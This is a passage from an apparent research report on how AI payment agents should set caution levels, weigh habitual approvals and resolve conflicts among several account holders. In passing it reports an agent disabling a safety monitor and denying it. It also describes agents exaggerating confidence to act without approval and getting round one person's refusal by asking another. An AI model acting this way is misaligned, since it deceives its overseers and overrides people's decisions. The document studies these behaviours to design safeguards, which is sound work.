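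The other study, *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), relied on what people said about themselves. In an online survey, 307 people in Britain and the United States wrote short statements about their attitude to privacy. Together they then made 14,682 decisions about whether well-known phone apps should have access to things like their camera, contacts or location.

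Six language models that hadn't seen the statements agreed with the majority on 75% to 86% of the 111 tasks. Individual decisions were harder to match, and GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of them without the person's statement and 70.4% with it. The statement's effect varied widely, raising agreement by as much as 55 percentage points for some people and lowering it by as much as 33 for others. The people whose agreement fell most included some who described themselves as permissive but refused most requests, and others who did the opposite.

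Copying people faithfully can also be unsafe, because they tend to grant too much. In six of the tasks, the app made requests it had no apparent need to make, and people refused these only 55% of the time. Wu and colleagues also found that when participants wrongly believed a task needed an item of data, they shared it 78% of the time.

Overall, personal statements reduced the share of cases in which a model allowed something the person had refused, from 16.4% to 10.4% for GPT-4o. But for the unnecessary requests, they doubled this share for Mistral Medium 3, from 4.4% to 8.8%.

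Groschupp and colleagues showed people GPT-4o's reasons when it disagreed with them. People then preferred the model's answer 49% of the time overall, 60% when it had been stricter than they were, and 27% when it had been more permissive. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have found the explanation persuasive. Still, the difference suggests that Ben would mind an unexpected question less than an unexpected payment.

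The researchers also tried requiring more confidence for "allow" than for "deny". When they accepted only GPT-4o's most confident "allow" decisions, it could handle 64% of cases without allowing anything the person had refused. But in 30% of its decisions, it refused something the person would have allowed. A payment agent that isn't confident enough to pay should usually ask rather than refuse, because Ben could lose his flat if it refused a genuine rent payment.

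Clatterbuck and colleagues note that women tend to be more risk-averse than men in some studies, but worry that using such group averages to set someone's agent would be stereotyping. It may also be inaccurate. Holt and Laury found that men made about half a safe choice fewer than women when prizes were small, but the difference disappeared when prizes were large. An operator that set Ben's agent by his sex would risk misjudging his caution when more money was involved.

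An account's purpose is usually a better guide than its owner's demographics. Wu and colleagues found that people chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment items but only 22% of financial ones. If Ben keeps his rent in a separate account, a mistake there would probably hurt him more than one in his holiday fund. But an account's purpose can also be misleading, since the holiday fund may be all he has to fall back on. A large balance in the charity's account doesn't mean that a mistake by Carol's agent would be harmless, because donors may have given the money for a single purpose.

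### Why a habitual "yes" is weak evidence

Ben may still need to see the agent's payment requests even if he has approved the last 30. Perhaps all 30 bills were genuine, in which case even a very cautious person would have approved them. He may also have stopped reading the requests.

Automatic approval does rise with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind the Digital Watch report, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic suggests that people had switched from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on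 the product from the start. Neither explanation requires anyone to have become more tolerant of risk.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracks 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. The submissions had not become noticeably smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects went down.

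The drop in comments suggests that many reviewers were looking less carefully. If they had only learned that the agents were reliable, they might have approved more while inspecting just as closely. But Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the code's quality, so they can't rule out that it improved and deserved fewer comments.

A controlled test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives clearer evidence of inattention. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands as they went. The software replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

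The testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support an automatic reviewer it was about to switch on for most customers. But its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. The same people can apparently be quite critical when the question seems worth their time. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

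### One update for Ben

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weaker a "yes" is as evidence when it comes from habit. Suppose Ben has agreed that the agent may pay small household bills. Some of these bills raise a doubt he can't resolve himself, such as an unfamiliar account number. In those cases, the agent explains the doubt and asks whether to pay now or wait a day for the bill to be verified.

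Say Ben is either relaxed, and would rather have the agent pay such bills without asking, or cautious, and wants to decide each time. The operator starts with a 30% probability that he is relaxed. If he reads the question, a relaxed Ben says "pay now" 90% of the time and a cautious Ben 50%. After one "pay now", the probability that he is relaxed is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.44.

Now suppose Ben reads only one question in five and approves the rest automatically. A relaxed Ben then says "pay now" 98% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) and a cautious Ben 90% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8). Because both nearly always approve, the answer hardly distinguishes them, and the probability rises only to 0.32. Over a longer run, the difference becomes dramatic:

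| Ben's answers | Probability he is relaxed, if he reads every question | If he reads one in five |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 30% |
| One "pay now" | 44% | 32% |
| Ten in a row | 99% | 50% |
| Ten in a row, then one "wait" | 97% | 17% |

If the operator wants to be 90% sure before it relaxes the setting, it needs six approvals in a row from Ben if he is paying attention but 36 if he isn't, and by the 36th he may well be reading even less.

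A refusal is equally strong evidence however few questions Ben reads, because he never says "wait" out of habit. A cautious Ben is five times as likely to refuse as a relaxed one. The operator therefore has a reason to tighten quickly and loosen slowly, apart from the possibility that a wrong payment does more harm than an extra question.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each answer as independent. In practice, the operator would have to estimate how often Ben reads before answering, perhaps from how quickly he responds. If it can't, it should assume his approvals mean little.

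### A procedure for setting and changing the level

The evidence suggests the following procedure. Researchers have tested some of its parts, mostly on other tasks, but not the whole procedure on payments.

| Step | What the operator does for Ben | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Start cautiously | Asks how willing he is to take risks, then gives him one of a few standard settings, leaning towards caution | A large survey tested the question; Clatterbuck and colleagues propose the standard settings but haven't tested them |
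| Estimate each kind of action separately | Keeps his approvals of water bills from loosening payments to new suppliers | Tested for data sharing, where wishes vary by subject; inferred for payments |
| Loosen slowly, tighten quickly | Waits for many informative approvals, but reacts to one clear refusal | Groschupp and colleagues tested unequal thresholds on recorded decisions; the rest is inferred |
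| Let estimates expire | Returns to the starting level after six months, or when his income or housing changes | Inferred |
| Show him the profile | Lets him read, correct or delete each estimate | Inferred |

Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the standard settings with a travel assistant. Someone who answers 0 or 1 on the ten-point scale arrives six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle arrives three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 arrives one hour before. The assistant then adjusts to what the person does, but only for that kind of decision. For Ben's payments, his answer should move the level only within the limit his budget sets.

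When the evidence favours a looser setting, the agent should suggest it openly. It could tell Ben that he has approved the last 12 water bills and ask whether to pay future ones up to $60 without checking with him. His answer would be a deliberate choice, which is better evidence than another 12 approvals. If he declines, the agent should keep asking about each bill and wait some time before suggesting the change again.

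Raising a person's caution level also takes some interpretation. If Ben says no to a payment, he might mean that this bill is wrong, that he is short of money this week, or that he never wants the agent to pay that company. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. The agent can ask Ben which he meant and be more careful with that kind of payment until he answers. If he rejects one magazine subscription, the agent shouldn't start asking him about his rent as well.

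Estimates need an expiry date because an agent that asks less often gets less of the evidence that could correct them. Once the agent stops asking Ben about water bills, he has few chances to show that he has changed his mind. If he loses his job in March, an estimate from January could let the agent keep taking risks he can no longer afford. When the estimate expires, the agent goes back to checking more often, but Ben's consent to the payments still stands.

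The profile should be short enough for Ben to read and should give the reason for each setting. One entry might read, "I pay water bills up to $60 without asking because you chose this on 3 March." In another, the agent might state that it guessed his attitude to new suppliers from only four answers. Ben's corrections should take effect immediately, within the limit set by his budget.

The charity's profile should describe the organisation rather than Carol. If she approves every request within seconds, she may not be reading them carefully, which makes the treasurer's check more important.

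## Resolving conflicting instructions on a shared matter

Even with good profiles of Ana and Ben, the agent still doesn't know what to do with their joint account. Suppose the boiler pump in their flat fails. Ana tells the agent to pay Harlow Heating $600 for a new pump, and an hour later Ben tells it not to. The payment is a shared matter, meaning a decision that affects two or more principals, and both Ana and Ben are allowed to give instructions about it. The agent needs a rule for combining their instructions, but it should first check that they really disagree and that the disagreement is about a shared matter.

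### Is the conflict real?

On a separate matter, which affects only one principal, the agent should follow that principal's settings. If Ben writes "no more payments this week" while Ana's phone bill is due from her own account, the agent should still pay it. It should stop payments from Ben's account, and it may need to ask him whether he also meant the joint one.

The agent can sometimes split a shared matter into separate ones. If Ana wants faster internet for an extra $20 a month and Ben doesn't, she can pay the difference herself. But splitting works only if one person's choice no longer affects the other. If both names are on the gas contract and Ana pays only her half of the bill, the supplier can still pursue Ben for the rest or cut off the flat's gas.

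Other disagreements are about facts. Ben may object to the $600 because he thinks Ana already paid it last week, which the agent can check. The agent also shouldn't treat silence as a conflict. If Ana approves the gas bill and Ben doesn't answer all day, her approval is enough unless both of them must approve. In that case, the agent should keep reminding him.

Ana and Ben may also have different caution levels without disagreeing about any particular bill. Suppose they equally split the $200 boiler service from earlier, where a mistake costs $29 on average after likely refunds. Ana's share of the loss is $14.50. Ben's counts as $43.50, because a lost dollar hurts him three times as much. If the agent is 94% sure of the invoice, the expected losses are $0.87 for Ana and $2.61 for Ben, so a $3 question isn't worthwhile for either of them alone. But one question protects both, and their combined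 expected loss is $3.48, so the agent should ask one of them. The joint payment therefore needs a caution level of 0.948, which is higher than Ana's level for her half alone (0.793) or Ben's for his (0.931).

If their attitudes to risk differ too, the agent can use the more cautious attitude to decide whether to ask, because an extra question is only a small inconvenience. Using it to decide whether to pay is a bigger step, since one person could then hold up every payment.

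### When one person outranks another

If the conflict is real, the simplest rule is for the agent to follow the person with higher authority. This suits organisations that have already decided who is in charge of what, although models don't always follow such rankings. The ranking also has to cover the matter in dispute. For example, the charity's chair may run its meetings but have no power to release a payment over the treasurer's objection.

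Ana and Ben are equals, so the rule can't settle their dispute. If the agent sided with Ana because she opened the account or pays more into it, it would be applying a ranking that nobody had agreed to.

### Counting approvals and refusals

People with equal authority can instead decide by counting approvals. Suppose the charity were choosing a new rule for its three officers: Carol, the treasurer and the chair. Each officer approves 10% of bad payments and refuses 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

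| Rule | Bad payment goes ahead | Good payment blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer may authorise | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| A majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All must agree, so any one may veto | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If one approval is enough, a bad payment fails only when all three officers refuse it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. Under majority rule, it goes through when exactly two officers are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three are (0.1³ = 0.1%). If approval must be unanimous, it goes through only when all three are wrong. The same calculations, with approval and refusal swapped, give the right-hand column.

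The best rule depends on how the loss from a bad payment compares with the gain from a good one. If 95% of the payments that reach the officers are good, letting any one officer authorise a payment is best when the loss is less than about twice the gain. Requiring a majority is best when the loss is between about 2 and 171 times the gain, and requiring unanimity is best above that.

The figure of 171 comes from the odds that the payment is good, which are 19 to 1 before anyone votes. Each officer is nine times as likely to approve a good payment as a bad one, so each approval multiplies the odds by nine and each refusal divides them by nine. Two approvals and one refusal therefore raise the odds to 171 to 1. The charity should overrule that majority only if a mistake would cost more than 171 times what a good payment gains. If delaying the $20,000 roof payment by a week would cost $50, for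 example, the ratio would be 400, so insisting on unanimity would be worth the delay.

Ana and Ben disagree, so there is no majority to follow. If they are equally reliable, her approval and his refusal cancel out, and the odds that the pump payment is right stay at 19 to 1. But if the $600 can't be recovered and paying today saves only $20, the possible loss is 30 times the saving. Because 30 is greater than 19, the agent should hold back until it knows more.

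All this depends on the officers' errors being independent. Suppose 5% of false invoices are good enough to fool everyone, while each officer's overall error rate stays at 10%. Unanimity then lets through 5.0% of bad payments, about fifty times as many as before, and a majority lets through 5.8%. The treasurer's signature adds little if the treasurer looks at the same convincing invoice as Carol, or just sees that Carol has approved it. The agent can help by asking each officer separately and hiding the answers until all have replied.

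### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines the danger of letting any one member of a group act alone. If the members all want the same good result and each can act alone, whether the group acts depends on its most optimistic member, so it will act too often even if everyone is careful. Suppose an action would do harm, and each person's estimate of its value contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation equal to that harm. One person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, but with five people, at least one would go ahead 58% of the time.

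"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should hold back enough that the group acts about as often as it should. To do this, people might share their evidence first, allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic member, or defer to a group decision. The principle also applies to blocking, because when any one person can stop an action, the most pessimistic member decides and the group acts too rarely.

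An agent could make the curse worse by choosing whom to ask. If Ben refuses the pump, the agent could get around his refusal by asking Ana and paying once she agrees. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks might learn to start with whoever usually agrees. It should therefore decide whose answers count before it asks anyone, and record refusals as well as approvals.

But the curse concerns people who want the same thing and differ in their estimates. Ana and Ben may both know that the invoice is genuine and that the pump would work, and still want different things. The agent can't learn how much each of them cares by counting votes.

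### Adding up the benefits

To account for strength of feeling, an agent could choose the option with the greatest total benefit. Suppose the gas supplier offers $180 off if the flat pays for a year in advance. Ana and Ben would each save $90, but paying early would push Ben into his overdraft and cost him $110 in charges, leaving him $20 worse off. With the threefold weight, the agent counts that as a loss of 60, against Ana's gain of 90. The total is +30, so the agent pays in advance, putting Ben into debt to save Ana money she doesn't need.

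The agent could instead choose whatever is best for the person who does worst. It would then pay monthly, which costs Ben nothing. But this rule can be just as unreasonable, because a $1 loss to Ben would outweigh any saving for Ana. It might be better for Ana to give Ben $40 of her saving, which would leave her $50 better off and him $20 better off. The agent can suggest this but can't move Ana's money without her consent.

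Adding up benefits also rewards exaggeration. If Ben claimed that his overdraft charges would be $121 instead of $110, his loss would count as 93, and the total would fall to −3. Weighting his losses to protect him gives him more reason to exaggerate, since every dollar he adds counts three times. Ana could respond by inflating her own gain.

### Multi-principal assistance games

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) analyses this incentive mathematically. An assistance game is a model in which a robot tries to help a person whose preferences it has to learn. In the multi-principal version, one robot serves several people, each with a private reward function that measures how much they value what happens. In the case the paper studies most closely, each person first performs the task, and the robot learns their preferences by watching. The robot then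 acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards.

A robot serving several people maximises their total benefit, while each person wants the best result for themselves, so a person can gain by giving a misleading demonstration. This conflict doesn't arise with one person, because the robot and the person have the same objective.

Suppose the payment agent watches how much Ana and Ben each try to keep in reserve for the flat, then keeps the average. Ana wants $200 and Ben wants $800, so if both are honest, the agent keeps $500. But if Ben acts as if he wants $1,400, the average becomes the $800 he really wants. In general, with *N* people, his best demonstration is *N* times his own target minus the sum of what the others demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues derive a strategy of this form against a common family of learning methods. They also show that a computer can find the best misleading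 demonstration efficiently, so the difficulty of working out how to cheat offers little protection.

Whether people benefit from being honest about their preferences can depend on how much they disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an earlier workshop paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), describes a test in which two simulated people demonstrated their preferences to a robot on a small grid. The second person did best by being honest when the two people's tastes overlapped, but did better by misleading the robot when they valued entirely different features of the grid.

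It would be convenient if a cleverer rule could remove the incentive. But a 1978 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard severely limits the options. Call a rule "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever everyone else does. Under broad conditions, a rule can be straightforward only if it:

- limits the possible outcomes to two,
- lets one person choose, or
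- picks at random between rules of these kinds.

A vote on whether to buy the pump has only two outcomes, so Ana and Ben gain nothing by voting against their real wishes. If the agent adds a third option, such as repairing the old pump for $150, one of them may do better by hiding what they want. Limiting the vote to two options avoids this, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever chooses them, which could be the agent.

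Fickinger and colleagues get round the theorem by having people do enough of the work themselves that misleading the robot costs them something. They call this a "collegial" mechanism. Person *i* now chooses a demonstration to maximise

*β* × (*R*<sub>*i*</sub> from their own demonstration) + (expected *R*<sub>*i*</sub> from the robot's later actions),

where *β* is how much the direct results of the demonstration matter to them compared with the robot's actions. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, the researchers show that every rule becomes straightforward once *β* exceeds *M*. For a single choice, the reason is simple. A false demonstration costs the person at least one unit of reward, multiplied by *β*, while changing the robot's behaviour can gain them at most *M*.

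A smaller *β* still reduces manipulation. In a vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, a third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation when *β* is 0. This falls to a ninth when *β* is 1, where each voter cares as much about their own choice as about the group's. For Ben, a real cost might be setting aside $1,400 of his own money for a month to convince the agent that he wanted such a large reserve.

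The mechanism fits payments less well than this suggests. If the largest reward is 100 units, the guarantee requires Ana's and Ben's own actions to matter more than 100 times as much to them as the agent's. But they use the agent so that they don't have to pay bills themselves. As the workshop paper points out, people's own demonstrations carry less weight the more often the robot acts. Giving the agent more autonomy therefore weakens the protection.

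Unequal wealth is also a problem. Ana could set aside $1,400 with little hardship, so a false demonstration would be easier for her than for Ben. Fickinger and colleagues recognise a similar problem in voting systems where people pay to show how strongly they feel, because willingness to pay is a poor guide to benefit when wealth is unequal. The workshop paper assumes in one of its models that every person's rewards add up to the same total. This prevents anyone from inflating all their claims at once, but it also removes the difference in stakes that gave Ben's losses extra weight.

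Even honest answers wouldn't settle what the agent should maximise. Through the mechanism, the agent can learn Ben's true loss from paying for the gas in advance, but if it maximises the sum of everyone's gains and losses, it will still put him into debt.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers have written their own conflict rules, mostly for conflicts between people of different rank. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out a chain of command with five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. When two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level prevails, or the later one if both are at the same level.

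OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it includes an updated chain of command and expanded guidance on side effects. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

The later-message rule makes sense when one person changes their mind. On a joint account where Ana and Ben both write as users, it would favour whoever spoke last. If Ben cancelled the pump and Ana repeated her instruction a minute later, the agent would pay for it. The operator can prevent this with a higher-level instruction that neither user may override the other's objection to a shared payment.

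The 2025 version also required an agent and its user to agree on the limits of a task, including how much the agent could spend and when it had to pause. Each agreement had to expire at a set time, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new one. Only the original user or developer could approve an extension. This safeguard is useful, but on a joint account the "original user" could be whichever of Ana and Ben started the task.

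The 2025 version told models to avoid irreversible side effects where possible and to prefer actions they could easily undo themselves. In March 2026, OpenAI described this guidance as a set of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. According to Mowshowitz, the October version moved the guidance from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz also reports an AI model's assessment that the move changes little in practice, given what users could already do. That may be true when one person bears the consequences. But if Ana tells the agent not to worry about side effects, some may affect Ben, so the operator should require his agreement as well.

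In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In a passage of the new version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made, so the agent can't pay for the pump just because it expects Ben to eventually agree.

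Anthropic's constitution favours caution more directly. Claude should scrutinise requests to loosen its default behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. If an operator gives conflicting instructions, one more permissive and one more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. These rules were written for other situations, but extending them to Ana and Ben would suggest favouring Ben's request to wait over Ana's request to pay.

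Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, goes further on people's ability to stop a model. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For the joint account, this suggests that Ben should be able to halt a transfer Ana has started. The agent also shouldn't bypass his decision by charging the pump to Ana's card and then taking half the cost from the joint account. OpenAI's new version similarly bans avoiding restrictions through delegation or indirect action, according to Mowshowitz.

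Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't fully follow its own document either. Constantin adds that, a week before the new version appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its own agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied doing so. Ben's hold, like the charity's two-signature check, therefore belongs in the payment software.

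### Can one cautious person obstruct everyone else?

An agent that always follows the more cautious instruction gives each person a veto, so larger groups block more good actions. With the same 10% rate of wrong refusals, three people block 27.1% of good actions, five block 41% and ten block 65%. People can also use a veto to bargain or out of spite. Ben could refuse to approve the gas bill until Ana agreed to sell the sofa, and either of them could freeze the account after a quarrel.

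Doing nothing also has consequences. In OpenAI's 2025 version, the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That may be sensible for an AI company's most serious prohibitions, but the flat's rent is due whether or not Ana and Ben agree. Some requests that sound careful are harder to reverse than a payment. If Ben says, "Cancel the home insurance until we've checked the price," a fire in the meantime could cost far more than the premium.

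The asymmetry in favour of caution is still reasonable where a false alarm costs little. If someone forged Ben's message about the pump, or Ben misunderstood the invoice, a pause of a few hours does almost no harm, whereas a wrong payment might be permanent. As waiting becomes more expensive, the case for it weakens. The agent should therefore compare what each instruction would make hard to undo, instead of obeying whichever sounds more careful:

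| Ben's request | What would be hard to undo if the agent obeyed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay for the pump today | Very little, if the supplier holds it until Friday | Pause the payment |
| Don't pay the rent | Late fees, then possibly the tenancy | Pause briefly, but pay on the last safe day if Ana may approve rent alone |
| Cancel the home insurance | Any loss while the flat is uninsured | Keep the policy until both agree |

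In the rent example, Ana's approval gives the agent permission to pay, and missing the deadline would hurt both her and Ben. If the account required both approvals, the agent couldn't pay over Ben's objection. It should then warn them before the deadline, and Ana could pay from her own account.

A pause is also easier to defend than a veto because it ends. The operator can limit it to the disputed payment and send the matter to someone else if Ana and Ben haven't settled it after, say, two days. Ben would then gain little by blocking the gas bill for leverage, because he could only delay it briefly. He should be able to pause a payment without giving a reason, since he may have noticed something he can't yet explain, but he shouldn't be able to renew the pause indefinitely.

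The limits won't stop all obstruction, because someone could still object to every payment in turn. Even a two-day delay can be harmful if the heating is off in January. Repeated objections are a sign that the joint account no longer suits the people who share it. The agent can point this out and suggest moving more bills to separate accounts, but it shouldn't quietly ignore one of the account holders.

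### A procedure for the joint account

The following procedure combines these ideas, though nobody has tested it as a whole. It works best if Ana and Ben decide, when they open the account, which payments either may approve alone and who should help if they can't agree. Suppose either may approve up to $1,000 alone, Harlow Heating will hold the pump until Friday, and the $600 is non-refundable.

1. **Pause the irreversible part.** The payment software holds the $600 transfer, and neither a repeated instruction from Ana nor a message from another agent can release it. The hold has an end date, here Thursday evening, which leaves time to act before the supplier's deadline.

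2. **Continue what is undisputed.** The agent still pays the gas bill and buys the groceries. It can also ask Harlow Heating for more time, get a second quote and find out whether a repair would work. But it shouldn't book a fitter for the new pump, because a cancellation fee would put pressure on Ben to agree.

3. **Tell both people what they are entitled to know.** Each gets the same account of the amount, the objection, the deadline and what happens next. If Ben told the agent privately that he is overdrawn, it should leave that out and ask him whether he wants to share it. The message to Ana might read: "Ben has asked me not to pay the $600 for the pump. I've put it on hold until Thursday evening. Everything else is going ahead as usual." It shouldn't blame the delay on the supplier to spare anyone's feelings.

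4. **Refer the dispute to someone with authority.** Ana and Ben come first, because they may settle it once they see the other quote or agree that Ana will pay a larger share. If they don't, the agent sends the facts to the person they named in advance. The operator can explain what the account's rules allow, but it has no business deciding whether the flat needs a new pump. For a dispute between Carol and the treasurer, the charity's board would be the obvious choice.

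If Ana and Ben never named anyone to break a tie, the agent shouldn't take on that role. It can leave the $600 in the account, warn them both that the supplier's offer is about to expire, and remind Ana that she can buy the pump with her own money.

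## Training an agent to adjust to each person

Payment software can hold Ana's $600 transfer until Thursday, but it can't determine whether Ben's message was an objection or a question, or write to them both without mentioning his overdraft. The model has to do both, and ordinary training does little to teach it to treat two people differently.

### How averaging produces one caution level

In the $200 boiler invoice example, the caution level was 0.897 for Ana and 0.966 for Ben. A developer could train a model on equal numbers of bills from people like Ana and people like Ben without showing it whose bill it has. Because training reduces the total cost, the model would learn to act as if every mistake cost $58, the average of Ana's $29 and Ben's weighted $87. Questions still cost $3, so everyone would get a caution level of 1 − 3/58 = 0.948.

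That level suits neither of them. The agent asks Ana a question she doesn't need when it is 92% sure, and pays Ben's bill without asking when it is 95% sure. If nine in ten customers resemble Ana, the average loss falls to $34.80 and the shared level to 0.914, so the agent treats Ben almost as it should treat Ana. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would still have no information about whose money it was spending.

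### What the training data needs

The model therefore has to see a verified label for each speaker and a profile of the person whose money is at stake. It also needs examples in which the same request properly leads to different actions. Suppose everyone below has agreed to let the agent pay routine bills, and the agent is 95% sure that the $200 invoice is genuine:

| Whose bill, and what the agent knows | Response to reward |
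|---|---|
| Ana's; she has ample savings | Pay |
| Ben's; his rent is due next week | Ask Ben |
| Ben's; he has now saved three months' pay | Pay |
| The charity's; only Carol has approved it | Ask the treasurer |
| The charity's; Carol and the treasurer have approved it | Pay |
| Ana's; the request comes from Ben | Don't pay, and check with Ana |

The third row stops the model from learning to ask whenever it sees Ben's name. Names and writing styles should also vary independently of the stakes, or the model may treat anyone who writes like Ben as short of money.

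Researchers already produce data of this kind with simulated people. In *TellOnce* (2026), each simulated user has a private profile of preferences, with conditions and exceptions, and the agent sees only the feedback that the user sends. If a traveller in a task expresses a preference, the researchers don't automatically count it as the user's own. A payment agent also needs to keep other people's preferences separate from the user's, so that the landlord's wish to be paid early doesn't end up in Ben's profile.

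The simulated users in *PrefIx* (2026) each have one of 31 settings, such as preferring a fast pace, and may reveal it only through the way they talk. Working with them is good practice for an agent that has to learn how each person likes to be asked. But Ben's limits should be in the profile, because an agent shouldn't have to work out from his tone that he can't risk a mistake.

A developer can also adapt the model itself to each person. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first trains an assistant on preferences that many simulated people share, then slightly adjusts the assistant's internal activity for each user, on the user's own device. In a 34-person study, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses. For payments, a written profile has the advantage that Ben can read and correct it.

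### A reward that charges each person's costs

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score on practice tasks, and the score for a payment could follow the earlier act-or-ask comparison. For principal *i*, a proposed reward is

*R* = *G*<sub>*i*</sub> (if the agent makes a right payment) − *L*<sub>*i*</sub> (if it makes a wrong one) − *c*<sub>*i*</sub> (for each question).

Nobody has trained a payment agent this way. In principle, an agent trained with this one reward would pay Ana's invoice without asking but ask Ben about his, even when it is 95% confident about both. For a joint bill, the developer would add up the losses of everyone affected.

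As before, the formula does not include permission. During practice tasks, the payment tool should block any unauthorised payment, and the agent should lose points for attempting one. The developer also has to score the agent on whether the simulated invoice was genuine, not on the agent's report that all went well.

Training an agent to account for rare, large losses is harder. The acceptable error rate for the charity's $20,000 roof payment was about one in 6,700, so a model trained on a few thousand such bills may never encounter a mistake.

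Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tested the closest existing reward. They made coding and research requests vague, and had a language model play users with 20 different preferences about interaction, such as wanting no questions or wanting them all at the start. Twelve preferences appeared in training and eight did not. The agent earned points for completing the task and lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would take the user real work. It also lost points for ignoring the user's preference. Removing parts of the reward had large effects on the coding task:

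| What the reward included | Task score | Sessions with little effort for the user | Sessions that followed the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and cost of questions | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The last column counts only sessions in which the agent asked something. An agent trained only to finish tasks got worse at following people's preferences, and worse still when it was also penalised for asking questions but not rewarded for following preferences. The full reward also improved behaviour on the eight preferences the agent had not encountered before, which suggests it had learned more than a list of specific preferences.

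The training partly carried over to real people. When 33 people with programming experience tried the agents, they rated the trained model 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the model it started from and 3.79 for GPT-5. They thought the trained model asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases, though some complained that its questions were generic or excessive.

None of the 20 preferences concerned how much harm a mistake would cause. The training formula also limits each score to between 0 and 1. That is reasonable for coding tasks, but with payments the formula would treat Ben's $87 loss and the charity's $20,000 loss as equally bad.

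Other recent work trains models to ask at the right moment without adjusting to the person's stakes. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards both the decision to ask and the quality of the question, as judged by another language model. The phone agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) learns from examples to ask when an instruction is ambiguous and to hand back control before a payment or deletion. Changing a default can annoy some users. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when a user expects it to carry on.

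### When an agent gains by sounding sure

An operator might have the agent state its confidence and let software compare that figure with Ben's caution level. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong if training also rewards the agent for acting without approval.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure of Ben's bill. If it reports 0.95, it falls short of 0.966 and has to ask. If it reports 0.966, it loses a little for inaccuracy but collects the reward for acting alone. Let *p* be its true chance of being right, *t* the threshold and *R* the value of the task. Let *w*<sub>*C*</sub> and *w*<sub>*A*</sub> be the weights that training puts on accurate confidence and on autonomy. With a standard accuracy penalty, the squared difference between the report and *p*, the agent gains by exaggerating when

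*w*<sub>*A*</sub>*R* > *w*<sub>*C*</sub>(*t* − *p*)².

Here the gap is 0.016, and its square is roughly 1/4,000, so even a tiny reward for autonomy is enough to make the agent exaggerate its confidence. An agent that was only 70% sure would need a reward of about 7% of the accuracy weight before it exaggerated. Small exaggerations need the least reward and are also the hardest to detect. The number of payments needed to detect one grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this one could take thousands of payments, and Ben pays only a handful of bills a month.

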